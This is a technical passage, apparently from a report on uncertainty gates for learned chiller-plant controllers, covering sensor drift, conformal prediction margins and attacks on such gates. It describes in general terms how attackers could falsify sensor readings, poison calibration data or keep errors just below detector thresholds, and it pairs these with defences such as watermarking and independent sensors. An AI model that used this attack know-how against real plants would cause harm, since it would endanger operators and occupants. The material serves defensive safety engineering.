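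| Sensor, sudden | A technician recalibrates a sensor | Can jump | Can jump either way | Either |

Gates work best in the case of the new tenant, because the score rises when the models have less relevant data. With the fouled condenser, the inputs still resemble the training data, so the score stays low as the predictions get worse. A gradual sensor fault can make even a score based on the measured outcome misleading, because the faulty sensor supplies that measurement.

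### Fouling, recalibration and new software in BCOOLER's plants

Luo and colleagues describe most of these changes. Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months to years as mineral scale, biofilms, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers, and regain efficiency immediately when someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift from their original settings, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. The software that turned BCOOLER's actions into commands for the equipment changed several times during the live experiment. After such a change, a familiar action may no longer have the effect recorded in the logs.

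The team could see the sensor drift in a simple plot. When only one chiller is running, the water leaving it is also the water in the common supply pipe, so the sensors at the two points should agree. They often didn't, and the gap changed abruptly after a recalibration. Even perfect sensors can give slightly different readings here because they are in slightly different places.

BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far, so it would correct only slowly for a change in a sensor. If a recalibration shifted one reading by 2°F after 45 days, and nothing else in the readings revealed the change, the networks would learn roughly the average of the old and new readings. Ten days later, the new data would make up only 18% of the total, and the predictions would still be off by about 1.6°F. All ten networks would agree despite the error because they learn from the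 same mixture. Discarding the old data would remove the error faster but leave the models with fewer than 300 new examples a day.

### A 2°F difference between two sensors

BCOOLER had to keep the supply water at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor in the common pipe. Each chiller held its setpoint using its own sensor, which in some cases read 2°F higher than the master sensor. Setting such a chiller to 45°F gave a master reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements BCOOLER discovered.

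It was an improvement if the master sensor was accurate. But the logs would have looked the same if the chiller's sensor had been accurate and the master sensor had been reading 2°F low:

| Which sensor is wrong | Chiller's sensor | Master sensor | Actual water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's sensor reads 2°F high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |
| Master sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the second case the water is 2°F over its limit. The networks were trained on the master sensor's readings, so they all predict 45°F with almost no spread. The state and action resemble the training data, and the measured error is close to zero. No score computed from these readings can distinguish the two cases, and the hard limits allow any chiller setting from 40 to 52°F. An independent thermometer would show whether the water is over its limit.

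Repairing the sensor can also make the networks' predictions wrong. Suppose the chiller's sensor did read 2°F high, and a technician corrects it. A setpoint of 47°F now produces 47°F water, but the networks still predict 45°F, so the gate lets the action through. The master sensor will show the problem once the water has warmed. If the extra 2°F breaks one of the plant's limits, BCOOLER can then lose control to the old rules.

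### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a margin with a known error rate. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard version, which uses a calibration set the model has not trained on. For a chilled-water plant, an engineer could take 99 past decisions and, for each, subtract the predicted peak temperature from the measured one. If the 90th-smallest difference is 0.6°F, the next peak has a 90% probability of being at most 0.6°F above its prediction. The gate would then allow an action only if its predicted peak plus 0.6°F is within the limit.

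In general, with *n* past errors and a target miss rate α, the margin *q* is the ⌈*n*(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, and

P(next error ≤ *q*) = ⌈*n*(1 − α)⌉ / (*n* + 1),

if there are no ties. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the model doesn't have to be good. A bad model just gets a wide margin.

The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable. The next error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among itself and the 99 earlier ones, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Fouling breaks this assumption because it tends to make later errors larger. If the errors are initially normal with mean zero and fouling then makes the water 0.5°F warmer than predicted on average, the miss rate with a 0.6°F margin rises from 10% to 42%. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses conformal prediction in a planning controller, similarly warns that such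 guarantees fail once conditions differ from those in training.

The controller can also break the assumption that calibration data represent operating conditions. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out that a running controller leads the plant into different states from those in the calibration data. A search over many actions also favours actions whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) gives a conformal bound for the random actions in its logs, but leaves actions proposed by a planner to future work.

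Even a stricter threshold can reduce safety. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compared five learned filters, each of which hands control to a fallback when its safety estimate is too low. The filter with the widest conformal margin used its fallback too often and broke the safety limits in 11 of 50 trials (22%), against one of 50 (2%) for one of the others. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper attributes it partly to the new thresholds, which differed from the one used to collect the training data.

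### Adjusting the error level during operation

Gibbs and Candès drop the exchangeability assumption by correcting the margin after every outcome. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, updates the error level α*ₜ* with the rule

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The margin is the (1 − α*ₜ*) quantile of the past errors, so a lower level means a wider margin.

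With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.02, a miss lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.02 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.082, which widens the margin in the example with normal errors from 0.60 to 0.65°F. Each prediction that holds raises the level by 0.002. Nine of these cancel one miss, so the level stays steady when one decision in ten is a miss.

Whatever the data, the average miss rate over *T* decisions differs from the target by at most

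(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*T*γ),

where α₁ is the starting level. With these numbers, that is 46/*T*. For a plant with a decision every five minutes:

| Period | Decisions | Guaranteed range of the average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 0–100% |
| 1 day | 288 | 0–26% |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 7.7–12.3% |
| 30 days | 8,640 | 9.5–10.5% |

The guarantee does not cover the first four hours. Even a day that meets the target exactly has about 29 misses, and they could all occur on the same hot afternoon.

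Suppose that after a recalibration every peak is 2°F above its prediction, which is more than any past error. After six misses in a row, or half an hour, the level falls below zero. The method then makes the margin infinite, and the gate vetoes everything. Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments to keep the level stable. With that step, the level would take 23 misses, or almost two hours, to fall below zero. A cooling plant may tolerate slightly warm water for that long, but a chemical reactor might not tolerate an equivalent error.

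Quantile tracking, an alternative, adjusts the margin directly. With a step size of 0.1°F, each miss widens the margin by 0.09°F and each hit narrows it by 0.01°F. The margin never becomes infinite, but widening it from 0.6°F to more than 2°F takes 16 misses in a row, or 80 minutes.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of stock-market volatility. Its coverage stayed close to the 90% target even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed. But they averaged coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Five hundred decisions in a chilled-water plant take 42 hours, so coverage could be very poor for the first hour without the average showing it. Their theory for shorter periods assumed that the size of the shift is known and that nobody refits the model, whereas BCOOLER's engineers refitted theirs daily. *Conformal Inference for Online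 Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes both assumptions.

### Adaptive thresholds in simulated control

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* compared a fixed threshold with an adaptive one in simulation. A learned model estimated the safety of each proposed action, and a learned fallback took over if the estimate was below the threshold. The first task was to steer a car around two obstacles. The model was trained with exact steering and constant speed, but some tests added random disturbances to both. The second task was harder, with movable obstacles and only camera images as input. The table shows averages per run.

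| Test | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Fallback steps, fixed | Fallback steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as in training (about 605 steps) | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Disturbed steering (about 607 steps) | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Disturbed speed and steering (about 605 steps) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| Harder task, target miss rate 0.1 (1,000 steps) | 140.1 | 19.9 | 435.0 | 463.4 |

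The adaptive threshold reduced the number of unsafe steps in every test. But on the harder task, the car reached 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 5.92 with no gate.

However, a step counted as unsafe if the learned model gave it a low safety value, whether or not the car hit anything. The update also treats the model's estimate one step later as the true outcome. If the model cannot detect a hazard, it gives a high value both before and after the action, so the hazard never counts as a miss and the threshold doesn't tighten.

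The standard update also ignores how bad a miss was, so a peak 0.1°F above the margin lowers the error level as much as one 5°F above it. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a miss by 1 + β*c*, where *c* is the severity of any broken limit, from 0 to 1, and β is a weight. If β is 10 and the severity is 0.5, one miss counts as six. At a step size of 0.02, that miss lowers the error level from 0.10 to −0.018, which sets the margin to its maximum.

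In a standard simulation of an underpowered car on a hill, with a target of 0.1, this method broke the limits in 1.53% of steps and the standard method in 5.98%. This method's task score was about 7% worse. But with a target of 0.01, the standard method broke the limits in 0.89% of steps, with lower average severity and a slightly better task score than this method had at 0.1. Much of this method's advantage at equal targets may therefore come from being stricter overall.

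The new method is more clearly better at recovering quickly. In an excerpt from another simulation, the standard method broke the limits ten times after the system's dynamics changed, while Wu and colleagues' method broke them once, though the target there was a very permissive 0.5. Their guarantees also assume that some action always satisfies the tightened limit, which in practice requires a reliable fallback.

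### Missing outcomes after a veto

All these corrections depend on seeing what happened, and a veto prevents that. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) calls this a censored setting.

Retraining can't fix a gate's false vetoes if it uses only the actions that went through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example that fits a lender who sees repayments only from the applicants it accepts. Every applicant would repay, but the lender's first model accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. Retraining on those applicants strengthens the link between the feature and repayment as far as the model allows, so the lender keeps rejecting the other 90%. Data on all the applicants would have removed the link. A gate that starts with a false veto can get stuck with it in the same way.

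Vetoes can also distort the adaptive update. In the recalibration example, six misses make the margin infinite. The standard rule then counts each veto as a prediction that held and raises the level by 0.002. After about 20 minutes the margin is finite again and the gate may let actions through, even though no new evidence has arrived since it closed.

Engineers can avoid this by pausing the update during vetoes. Meanwhile, the models can keep predicting the results of the fallback's settings, which the plant does carry out. If a recalibrated sensor has put the models off by 2°F, these predictions will reveal the error without adding risk, but they won't reveal whether the vetoed action would have been harmful.

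#### Letting some vetoed actions through

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapted quantile tracking to cases where outcomes are only sometimes observed. They divide the step size by *p*, the probability of observing an outcome, so that each observed outcome also counts for the unseen ones. On Amazon share prices, with 10% of outcomes observed, small and medium step sizes kept coverage close to the target, while a large one could make the intervals very wide. The method requires *p* to be above zero, but a strict veto makes it zero for the actions it blocks, even in BCOOLER's exploratory steps.

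A gate could let through a random 5% of the actions it would otherwise veto, to learn their outcomes. But the margin would swing a lot. With a step size of 0.1°F, one miss among these actions would widen it by 1.8°F, and one success would narrow it by 0.2°F. It would also be expensive. In the earlier cost example, the gate made 87 vetoes a month and prevented 0.9 chiller trips at $20,000 each. Letting 5% through would reveal about four outcomes a month and cause an extra 0.045 trips, which would cost $900 on average. Avoiding the fallback would offset only about $90 of that.

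Smaller trials are less risky. Engineers could try 46°F instead of 50°F on a mild day, with an operator watching and a spare chiller already running. But success under those conditions would be weak evidence about 50°F on a hot day, so the actions that matter most would remain untested.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a related problem, a small share of random checks can be enough to maintain coverage. In each round, the system either makes a prediction or requests the right answer, so it gets no feedback on its own predictions. Over *T* rounds, it requests the answer in a random share of about *T*^(−1/3), and its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most an amount that shrinks at the same rate. With one decision every five minutes, the share is about 5% for a month and about 2% for a year.

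A gate has the opposite problem, since it gets outcome data only for the actions it allows. A query in their setting uses up one prediction, whereas in a plant it could trip a chiller. Their proof also assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, while a plant's next state depends on the last action. The lesson for a gate is to choose at random which vetoed actions to try. If operators tried only the ones that looked harmless, the results would make all vetoed actions look safer than they are.

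Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no trials. For each case whose outcome was not observed, the engineer gives a range for the probability of a good outcome, and training guards against the worst value in that range. This limits how far each retrained model can be from the one that full data would have produced, and the limit is tighter when fewer outcomes are missing and the ranges are narrower. In a simulated lending task, the results closely matched those from training with every outcome visible. But for an action that no plant has ever tried, the engineer might only be able to justify a range of 0 to 100%, which adds no information.

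### When retraining hides a fault

Retraining on recent data keeps the measured error low, which helps when the plant has changed but hides the fault when only the sensor has. Suppose the master sensor's reading falls by 0.1°F a month relative to the true temperature, and engineers retrain the models every month on the last three months of data. The models lag slightly, but the drift adds less than 0.3°F to their measured error. If the controller holds the reading at 45°F, the water is actually at 47.4°F after two years, and the models have been trained to treat this as normal. An attacker could cause the same result by altering the readings slowly enough.

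*Staying Alive* (2025) tested ways of maintaining neural networks under faults such as drift in a flow sensor for heavy naphtha, a liquid that refineries make from crude oil. Retraining reduced the error from 0.200 to 0.169, and continual updating reduced it to 0.165. But if a safety limit depends on the faulty sensor, fitting its readings more closely can make the gate more confident about a wrong temperature.

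Retraining is the right response to a fouled condenser, because the plant's behavior has changed and the gate needs predictions for the plant in its current state. A drifting sensor may produce much the same measured errors, so software that retrains automatically can't distinguish the two cases.

To help detect drift, engineers can keep a copy of the model from just after a sensor check and never retrain it. The retrained model runs the plant, and the frozen copy serves only as a reference. In the example, the frozen model's error grows to 2.4°F over the two years, which exposes the drift. The error would also grow after harmless changes such as a new pump, so someone has to investigate each alarm and approve a new reference when the change is legitimate.

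Limiting the size of automatic corrections has a similar effect. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) applies this to soft sensors, models that estimate quantities such as product quality between laboratory tests. A language model reads shift logs, maintenance records and some process signals, and the system corrects the soft sensor's output by a bounded amount. With a bound of 0.5°F, 1.9°F of the 2.4°F drift would remain for an engineer to notice.

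### Detecting a change and recalibrating after maintenance

A change-detection test checks whether recent errors still resemble earlier ones. With a 10% miss rate and 12 independent decisions an hour, the chance of five or more misses in one hour is 0.4%. After the 0.5°F shift that raised the miss rate to 42%, the chance is about 60%. An alarm set at five misses in an hour would therefore detect the shift in less than two hours on average. Before the shift, it would give a false alarm about every ten days.

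The test has to count misses against a fixed margin, because an adaptive margin widens until the miss rate returns to 10%, and then the count looks normal even though the plant has changed.

*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining when a monitoring measure stays above its threshold for several windows in a row. Requiring three consecutive hours above the threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the average delay after the shift to about nine hours. A cumulative sum of the frozen model's errors is a better test for slow drift, because it can detect the drift even when no single hour looks unusual.

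An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. *Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025) updates its model automatically whenever the prediction error passes a conformal threshold. This avoids needless updates, but in a plant the model could learn to fit a faulty sensor's readings as soon as the test detected the fault. It would be safer to tighten the gate first and retrain only after someone has checked the sensors.

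Maintenance is easier to handle because its date is known. After a cleaning, a recalibration or a software update, engineers can let the fallback run the plant while the models predict the results of the fallback's settings, and then compute a new margin from the prediction errors. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine errors, which take 45 minutes to collect, and a 1% rate requires at least 99, which take more than eight hours. Those errors cover only one day's weather and the fallback's settings, so for a while the margin should stay wider than the formula requires.

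Old data can remain useful if the technician records how far off the sensor was before repairing it. If the sensor read 2°F high, engineers can subtract 2°F from the last readings before the repair, and less from older ones if the error built up gradually.

The direction of the error also matters. Right after a cleaning, the water may be colder than the models predict, and a gate that scores the absolute error would become stricter even though the plant has more spare capacity. The adaptive filter tested on the simulated cars avoids this by counting only errors where the action was less safe than predicted.

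All of this depends on the people who run the gate being told about changes to the plant or its sensors. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, name changes to production processes as a cause of model drift, and a different team or an outside contractor may make those changes. If a contractor replaces a sensor overnight and tells nobody, the gate will still use the old margin the next morning.

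## Whether an attacker can get harmful actions through with high confidence

The fifth premise is that nobody can deliberately manipulate the score. Sensor failures and condenser fouling don't depend on the gate's threshold, but an attacker can choose which sensor to falsify, when, and by how much, so that the gate lets a harmful action through. A gate that missed 1% of hazards in past data may therefore miss every hazard an attacker arranges.

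Attackers have damaged plants before. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) gives several examples: an insider released millions of litres of sewage in Queensland, Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran, and an attack caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015. These plants had no confidence gates, but a gate would have depended on the same kinds of sensors and networks.

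### Confidence in a false reading

A gate computes its score *U*(*ŝ*, *a*) from the reported state *ŝ*, but the harm an action *a* causes depends on the plant's true state *s*. If two true states produce the same readings, the same action gets the same score in both, whether the engineer uses an ensemble, a novelty score or anything else computed from those readings.

An attacker can get a harmful action through with high confidence even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the readings describe a mild afternoon with few people in the building, and 48°F water kept everyone cool in 99.9% of past cases with such readings. A confidence of 99.9% is then correct for cases like those. If someone has falsified the readings and the building is full, this case is not like those, so the 99.9% doesn't apply.

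Let *p* be the probability of harm that the model estimates from honest readings, *r* the probability that the readings are false, and *h* the probability of harm if they are. The total is

P(harm) = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rh*.

With *p* = 0.1%, *r* = 1% and *h* = 50%, the total is 0.6%, six times the model's estimate. More training data or more networks can improve the estimate of *p*, but they don't change *r*.

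### Where an attacker could interfere

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on learned controllers: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policy. In a plant with a gate, four points of influence matter most.

| What the attacker alters | Could the score reveal it? | What else could reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
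| Sensor readings | Yes, if they don't fit together or don't follow from the last action; no, if they match an ordinary situation | An independent measurement |
| Training or calibration data | Not reliably, because these data define what is familiar and where the threshold lies | A trusted copy of older data or an older model |
| Model or gate software | No, because the altered software can output any score | A comparison with a trusted copy of the software |
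| Commands after the gate | Only after the action, and only if the readings are honest | The actual position of the equipment |

#### Sensor readings

A false sensor reading often conflicts with readings from other sensors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can evade anomaly detectors for industrial sensors, but correlations among many sensors make this harder for an attacker who controls only some of them.

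The protection disappears if the attacker controls everything the detector receives. Griffioen and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the plant and can change all its commands and readings. For a linear plant, no detector that only observes can distinguish this attack from normal operation, because the readings have the same statistical distribution in both cases. A transition score also fails, because the reported outcome always matches the prediction.

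One remedy is physical watermarking, in which the defender adds small, secret, random changes to the commands and checks that the sensor readings respond to them. Old recordings would fail this check because they contain the response to earlier changes. Watermarking is meant for attacks on the sensors. For an attacker who can also alter the commands, Griffioen and colleagues describe defences that secretly keep changing some of the system's parameters, so that the attacker's knowledge of the plant is always slightly wrong.

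Digital signatures can show that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. They don't help if someone has altered the conditions right around the sensor, because the sensor will then put a valid signature on a misleading measurement.

#### Training and calibration data

False records in the training data can make a dangerous situation count as familiar. Frequent retraining leaves less time to catch them. If the networks are retrained every day, as BCOOLER's were, a false record can affect decisions by the next morning.

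Engineers can make the threshold less sensitive to a few bad records. In the earlier conformal example, the margin was the 90th-smallest of 99 past errors, or 0.6°F. If an attacker could have changed at most five of those records, the 95th-smallest recorded error is at least as large as the 90th-smallest true one, so engineers can use it as the margin instead. If the errors are normally distributed, this change would widen the margin to about 0.77°F. The wider margin protects only against the assumed number of false records, and it adds some false vetoes.

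#### Software and commands

An attacker who can change the gate's software can make it output a low score for everything. The analysis by Griffioen and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it requires the state estimator and the detector to stay intact, for example inside a secure hypervisor, a protected layer of software that runs beneath the rest.

Another defense is software rejuvenation, in which the system periodically reloads the control software from a trusted copy. This relies on the plant's inertia to keep it safe during the reload, so it suits a cooling plant much better than a tokamak.

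Even if the gate works perfectly, an attacker could alter a command after the gate approves it, so that the gate approves 44°F but the chiller receives 50°F. Engineers could detect the change from a transition score once the water warms, or sooner from a record of the setpoint the chiller received. In BCOOLER's plants, the building management system could legitimately change an action, so engineers would also need a record of those changes to avoid false alarms.

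### False confidence and false doubt

An attacker can try to push the gate's uncertainty score down or up. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes over-confidence attacks, which threaten a system's integrity, from under-confidence attacks, which threaten its availability. A successful over-confidence attack on a gate gives a harmful action a low score, so the action goes through, while a successful under-confidence attack gives a harmless action a high score, so the fallback takes over.

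The harm from false doubt depends on the fallback. At BCOOLER's two sites, false doubt would mostly have lost the energy savings, since the old rules could run the plants indefinitely. It would be much worse in a data centre that runs its coolant warmer and relies on the learned controller to handle power spikes. An attacker there could cause overheating by making the gate hand control to the fallback just before a spike. Repeated false doubt could also lead tired operators to raise the threshold or switch the gate off, which would make it easier for an attacker to get harmful actions through with false confidence.

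The threshold trades one failure for the other. Suppose a harmless action normally scores 1.0 and a harmful one 3.0:

| Threshold | Drop in the harmful action's score needed for false confidence | Rise in the harmless action's score needed for false doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The two numbers always add up to 2.0, the gap between the scores, so if the attacker can move a score by more than 1.0 in either direction, no threshold prevents both failures. Moving the threshold helps only if one failure is much worse than the other. To resist both, engineers need to widen the gap or reduce how far anyone can move the score.

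A strict threshold can also reduce the learned controller's availability without any attacker. In Zhang's power network, the stricter setting sent about three-quarters of the test episodes to the fallback, so an attacker who falsely raised the uncertainty could have sent only the remaining quarter there.

A similar trade-off applies to detectors that compare predictions with readings. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives the threshold from the false-alarm rate that the engineer wants. With two sensors and normal errors, the squared discrepancy, measured in standard deviations, has to exceed −2 ln *A* for a false-alarm rate *A*:

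| False-alarm rate | Largest discrepancy that raises no alarm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 standard deviations |
| 1% | 3.0 standard deviations |
| 0.01% | 4.3 standard deviations |

In the earlier monthly-hazard example, about half of the vetoes were correct when the false-veto rate was 0.01%. An attacker could introduce sensor errors twice as large without being detected if the detector were set to that rate rather than 10%. An attacker could also keep the errors just under the limit all day, whereas random sensor errors rarely stay there for long.

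### How uncertainty responded to manipulated readings

Zhang tested whether the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rises when an attacker manipulates the sensor readings. In a simulated medium-voltage network, the attacks changed only the reported values, such as voltages and line loads, and left the true loads and solar output unchanged. One simulated attacker had full access to the learned model, and the other could only send it inputs and observe the results.

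Uncertainty generally rose throughout the 24-hour day as the manipulation grew stronger, most clearly for the attacker with full access. For the other attacker, it rose at several times of day, in a different pattern. This evidence is useful because manipulated readings can be so close to real ones that a simple distance score may miss them.

However, the attackers tried to worsen the predicted reward or constraint cost and ignored the uncertainty score. Its rise may have been a side effect, since the ensemble's members often had little data on readings that produce extreme predictions. An attacker who knew about the gate would also try to keep the score low. That is harder because the same false readings would have to achieve both goals, but Zhang's test didn't measure how much harder.

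It is also unclear how often the gate would have acted, because Zhang reports the rise in uncertainty but not the share of manipulated readings that would have triggered the fallback. The fallback threshold came from tests on a different network, and the critical states used to set it did not include manipulated readings, so its miss tolerance doesn't apply to them.

Crude interference is probably easier to notice. In the same network, strong random noise in the readings raised uncertainty far more than mild changes in the load and solar profiles did. This suggests that an attacker needs less skill to cause false doubt than false confidence, since almost any strange reading might cause doubt.

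### Training on manipulated inputs

Researchers have manipulated the uncertainty estimates of ordinary image classifiers. Ledda and colleagues asked whether adversarial training, a standard defence against wrong classifications, also protects these estimates. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it, paired with the correct answers.

Part of the protection comes from making the model less confident. For a choice between two classes, suppose that the true probability of one class is *z*, and that an attacker can shift the model's output by β. Under the paper's assumptions, adversarial training leads the model to output

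*z* − β(2*z* − 1).

If *z* is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the output is 0.82. The model is underconfident, so an attacker has to shift its output further to create false confidence. In a plant, the same effect would cause more false vetoes unless engineers recalibrated the threshold, which would remove some of the protection.

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads probability evenly across classes. For each image, they estimated the lowest and highest entropy that small changes could produce. Excluding one model whose result they consider unreliable, the average gap between the two was 15 to 40% of the maximum possible entropy for models with ten classes, and 20 to 33% for those with a thousand. After changes designed to raise confidence, nine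 of the 23 models were overconfident on average.

They also tested six of the models on unfamiliar images, which is closer to a gate's task. AUROC is again the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one.

| Unfamiliar images | Models | AUROC before | AUROC after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | Five of the six | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 |
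| New kinds of object | The sixth | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Handwritten digits | All six | 0.60–0.94 | 0.54–0.91 |

The defence usually kept the score from collapsing, but didn't keep it reliable. The sixth model shows why it is risky to choose a gate by its performance without an attack. Before the manipulation, it had the highest AUROC of the six on new objects. Afterwards its score was worse than chance, because unfamiliar images usually looked more certain than ordinary ones.

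These numbers probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since Ledda and colleagues say their attacks were not exhaustive. Entropy also measures aleatoric uncertainty, and they had few robust models that could estimate epistemic uncertainty, so the results provide little evidence about gates based on ensemble disagreement.

### Ensembles with different inputs

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, including a false sensor reading that every member receives and has learned to rely on. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives each member a different random selection of the sensors, so that one bad sensor affects only some members.

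The ensemble combines its members' proposed actions, giving more weight to members with low estimated uncertainty. After every step, it adjusts each member slightly towards the combined action. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot could no longer walk when one joint-angle reading shifted by 0.1. Ensembles in which each member had a 50% or 70% chance of receiving each reading recovered close to their original performance over 100 runs. An ensemble whose members received every reading did not recover, and no ensemble recovered with the adjustment switched off.

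These were simulated sensor faults. Lemmel and colleagues also added growing noise to two readings of a simulated running robot, which travelled further with the adjustment switched on. They did not test different kinds of fault in several sensors at once. The protection could weaken quickly as the number of false sensors grows. If ten members each receive a random half of the sensors, one false sensor leaves five members unaffected on average, and three leave 1.25. With five false sensors, there is a 27% chance that at least one member is unaffected.

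The weighting could also backfire. It works if a bad reading makes a member uncertain, but a plausible false reading might leave the affected members confident. The ensemble would then give them full weight, and the adjustment would pull the unaffected members towards the wrong action. For a gate, it would be safer to treat disagreement between members with different sensors as a reason for a veto, and to adjust the networks only after someone has checked the sensors.

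*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) combines three filters for the inputs of a single learned driver. The first adds a little random noise, the second is an autoencoder trained on normal readings, and the third keeps only the main directions of variation. The driver receives the average of their outputs. The table shows the collision rates in two simulated traffic situations.

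| | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Manipulation, no filter | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Manipulation, one filter | 0.24–0.26 | 0.39 |
| Manipulation, all three filters | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The improvement is large, but Mohan and colleagues used only one type of manipulation, which did not account for the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could try to design changes that get through them.

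A filter can also make a gate less effective. If an autoencoder turns abnormal readings into ordinary ones, a score computed from the filtered readings will be low, even when the abnormal readings are accurate and the plant is in trouble. The gate should therefore score the original readings as well.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses past sensor readings to protect drones against attacks such as false GPS signals. It trains a network to estimate the drone's physical state from those readings and reports that the network generalises better to unseen attacks. Past readings are useful in a plant too, because they can expose impossible changes, such as a large tank of water warming by 5°F in a second. They help less if the false readings change as slowly as real ones do.

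### From images to plants

The image results apply only partly to plants. Even a small colour image contains thousands of numbers, and the attackers in these tests could change all of them slightly. BCOOLER had 50 readings, and an attacker might be able to change only a few. Physical laws also connect the readings, so changing one without the others can produce an impossible combination.

On the other hand, Ledda and colleagues limited each change to about 3% or less of the brightness range, which keeps an altered image looking normal to a person. Plant readings have no such natural limit, because a temperature reading can be wrong by 10°F and still look normal if the plant often runs at the reported temperature. The controller's response to a false reading also changes the real plant, so errors can build up over many decisions, which can't happen with a single image.

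The image studies therefore show that a score can be accurate in ordinary use and still fail under manipulation. Their attack success rates don't carry over to a cooling plant. To estimate the rates there, engineers would need to test attacks on a simulator of that plant, assuming an attacker who knows about the gate and can reach only a realistic set of sensors.

### Measurements that the attacker doesn't control

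Griffioen and colleagues point out that every defence they review relies on some component that stays trustworthy. For a gate, the most useful one is often a plain sensor with its own wiring and display. If the master sensor reads 45°F and an independent thermometer reads 47°F, someone has to find out why. If only one of three independent sensors gives a false reading, the median stays within the range of the other two. This protection is lost if all three sensors are connected to the same compromised computer.

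Conservation of energy offers another check. Apart from small losses, the heat that a chiller rejects equals the heat it takes from the building plus the electrical energy its compressor uses. Suppose 1,200 gallons of water a minute return at 55°F, and the supply sensor reports 45°F when the water is really at 47°F. The reported temperatures imply a cooling load of 500 tons, while the heat rejected on the condenser side, minus the compressor's energy, implies 400 tons. That 100-ton gap is easy to notice. If the supply sensor were off by only 0.2°F, the gap would be 10 tons, which ordinary flow-meter errors could hide. The check also fails if the attacker controls the sensors on both sides.

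### Capping the harm

Limits on the equipment still work when every reading is false. In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) calculate how far a plant can move if its actuators receive the worst possible commands. They then tighten the actuator limits until the plant can't reach dangerous states, while restricting normal operation as little as possible. In an example with two actuators, reducing one range by 3% and the other by 28% was enough.

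Limiting how much the actuator can do per step bounds the deviation only if the plant tends to settle by itself. Suppose that 80% of any temperature deviation remains after each step, and that the actuator can add at most 1°C per step. The deviation can then never exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5°C. If 95% remains, the bound is 20°C. If deviations grow by themselves, there is no bound. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) reaches a similar result for attacks that never trigger the detector. If the plant and its controller are stable together, such attacks can only reach states within a bounded region. The plant is safe only if that region contains no dangerous states.

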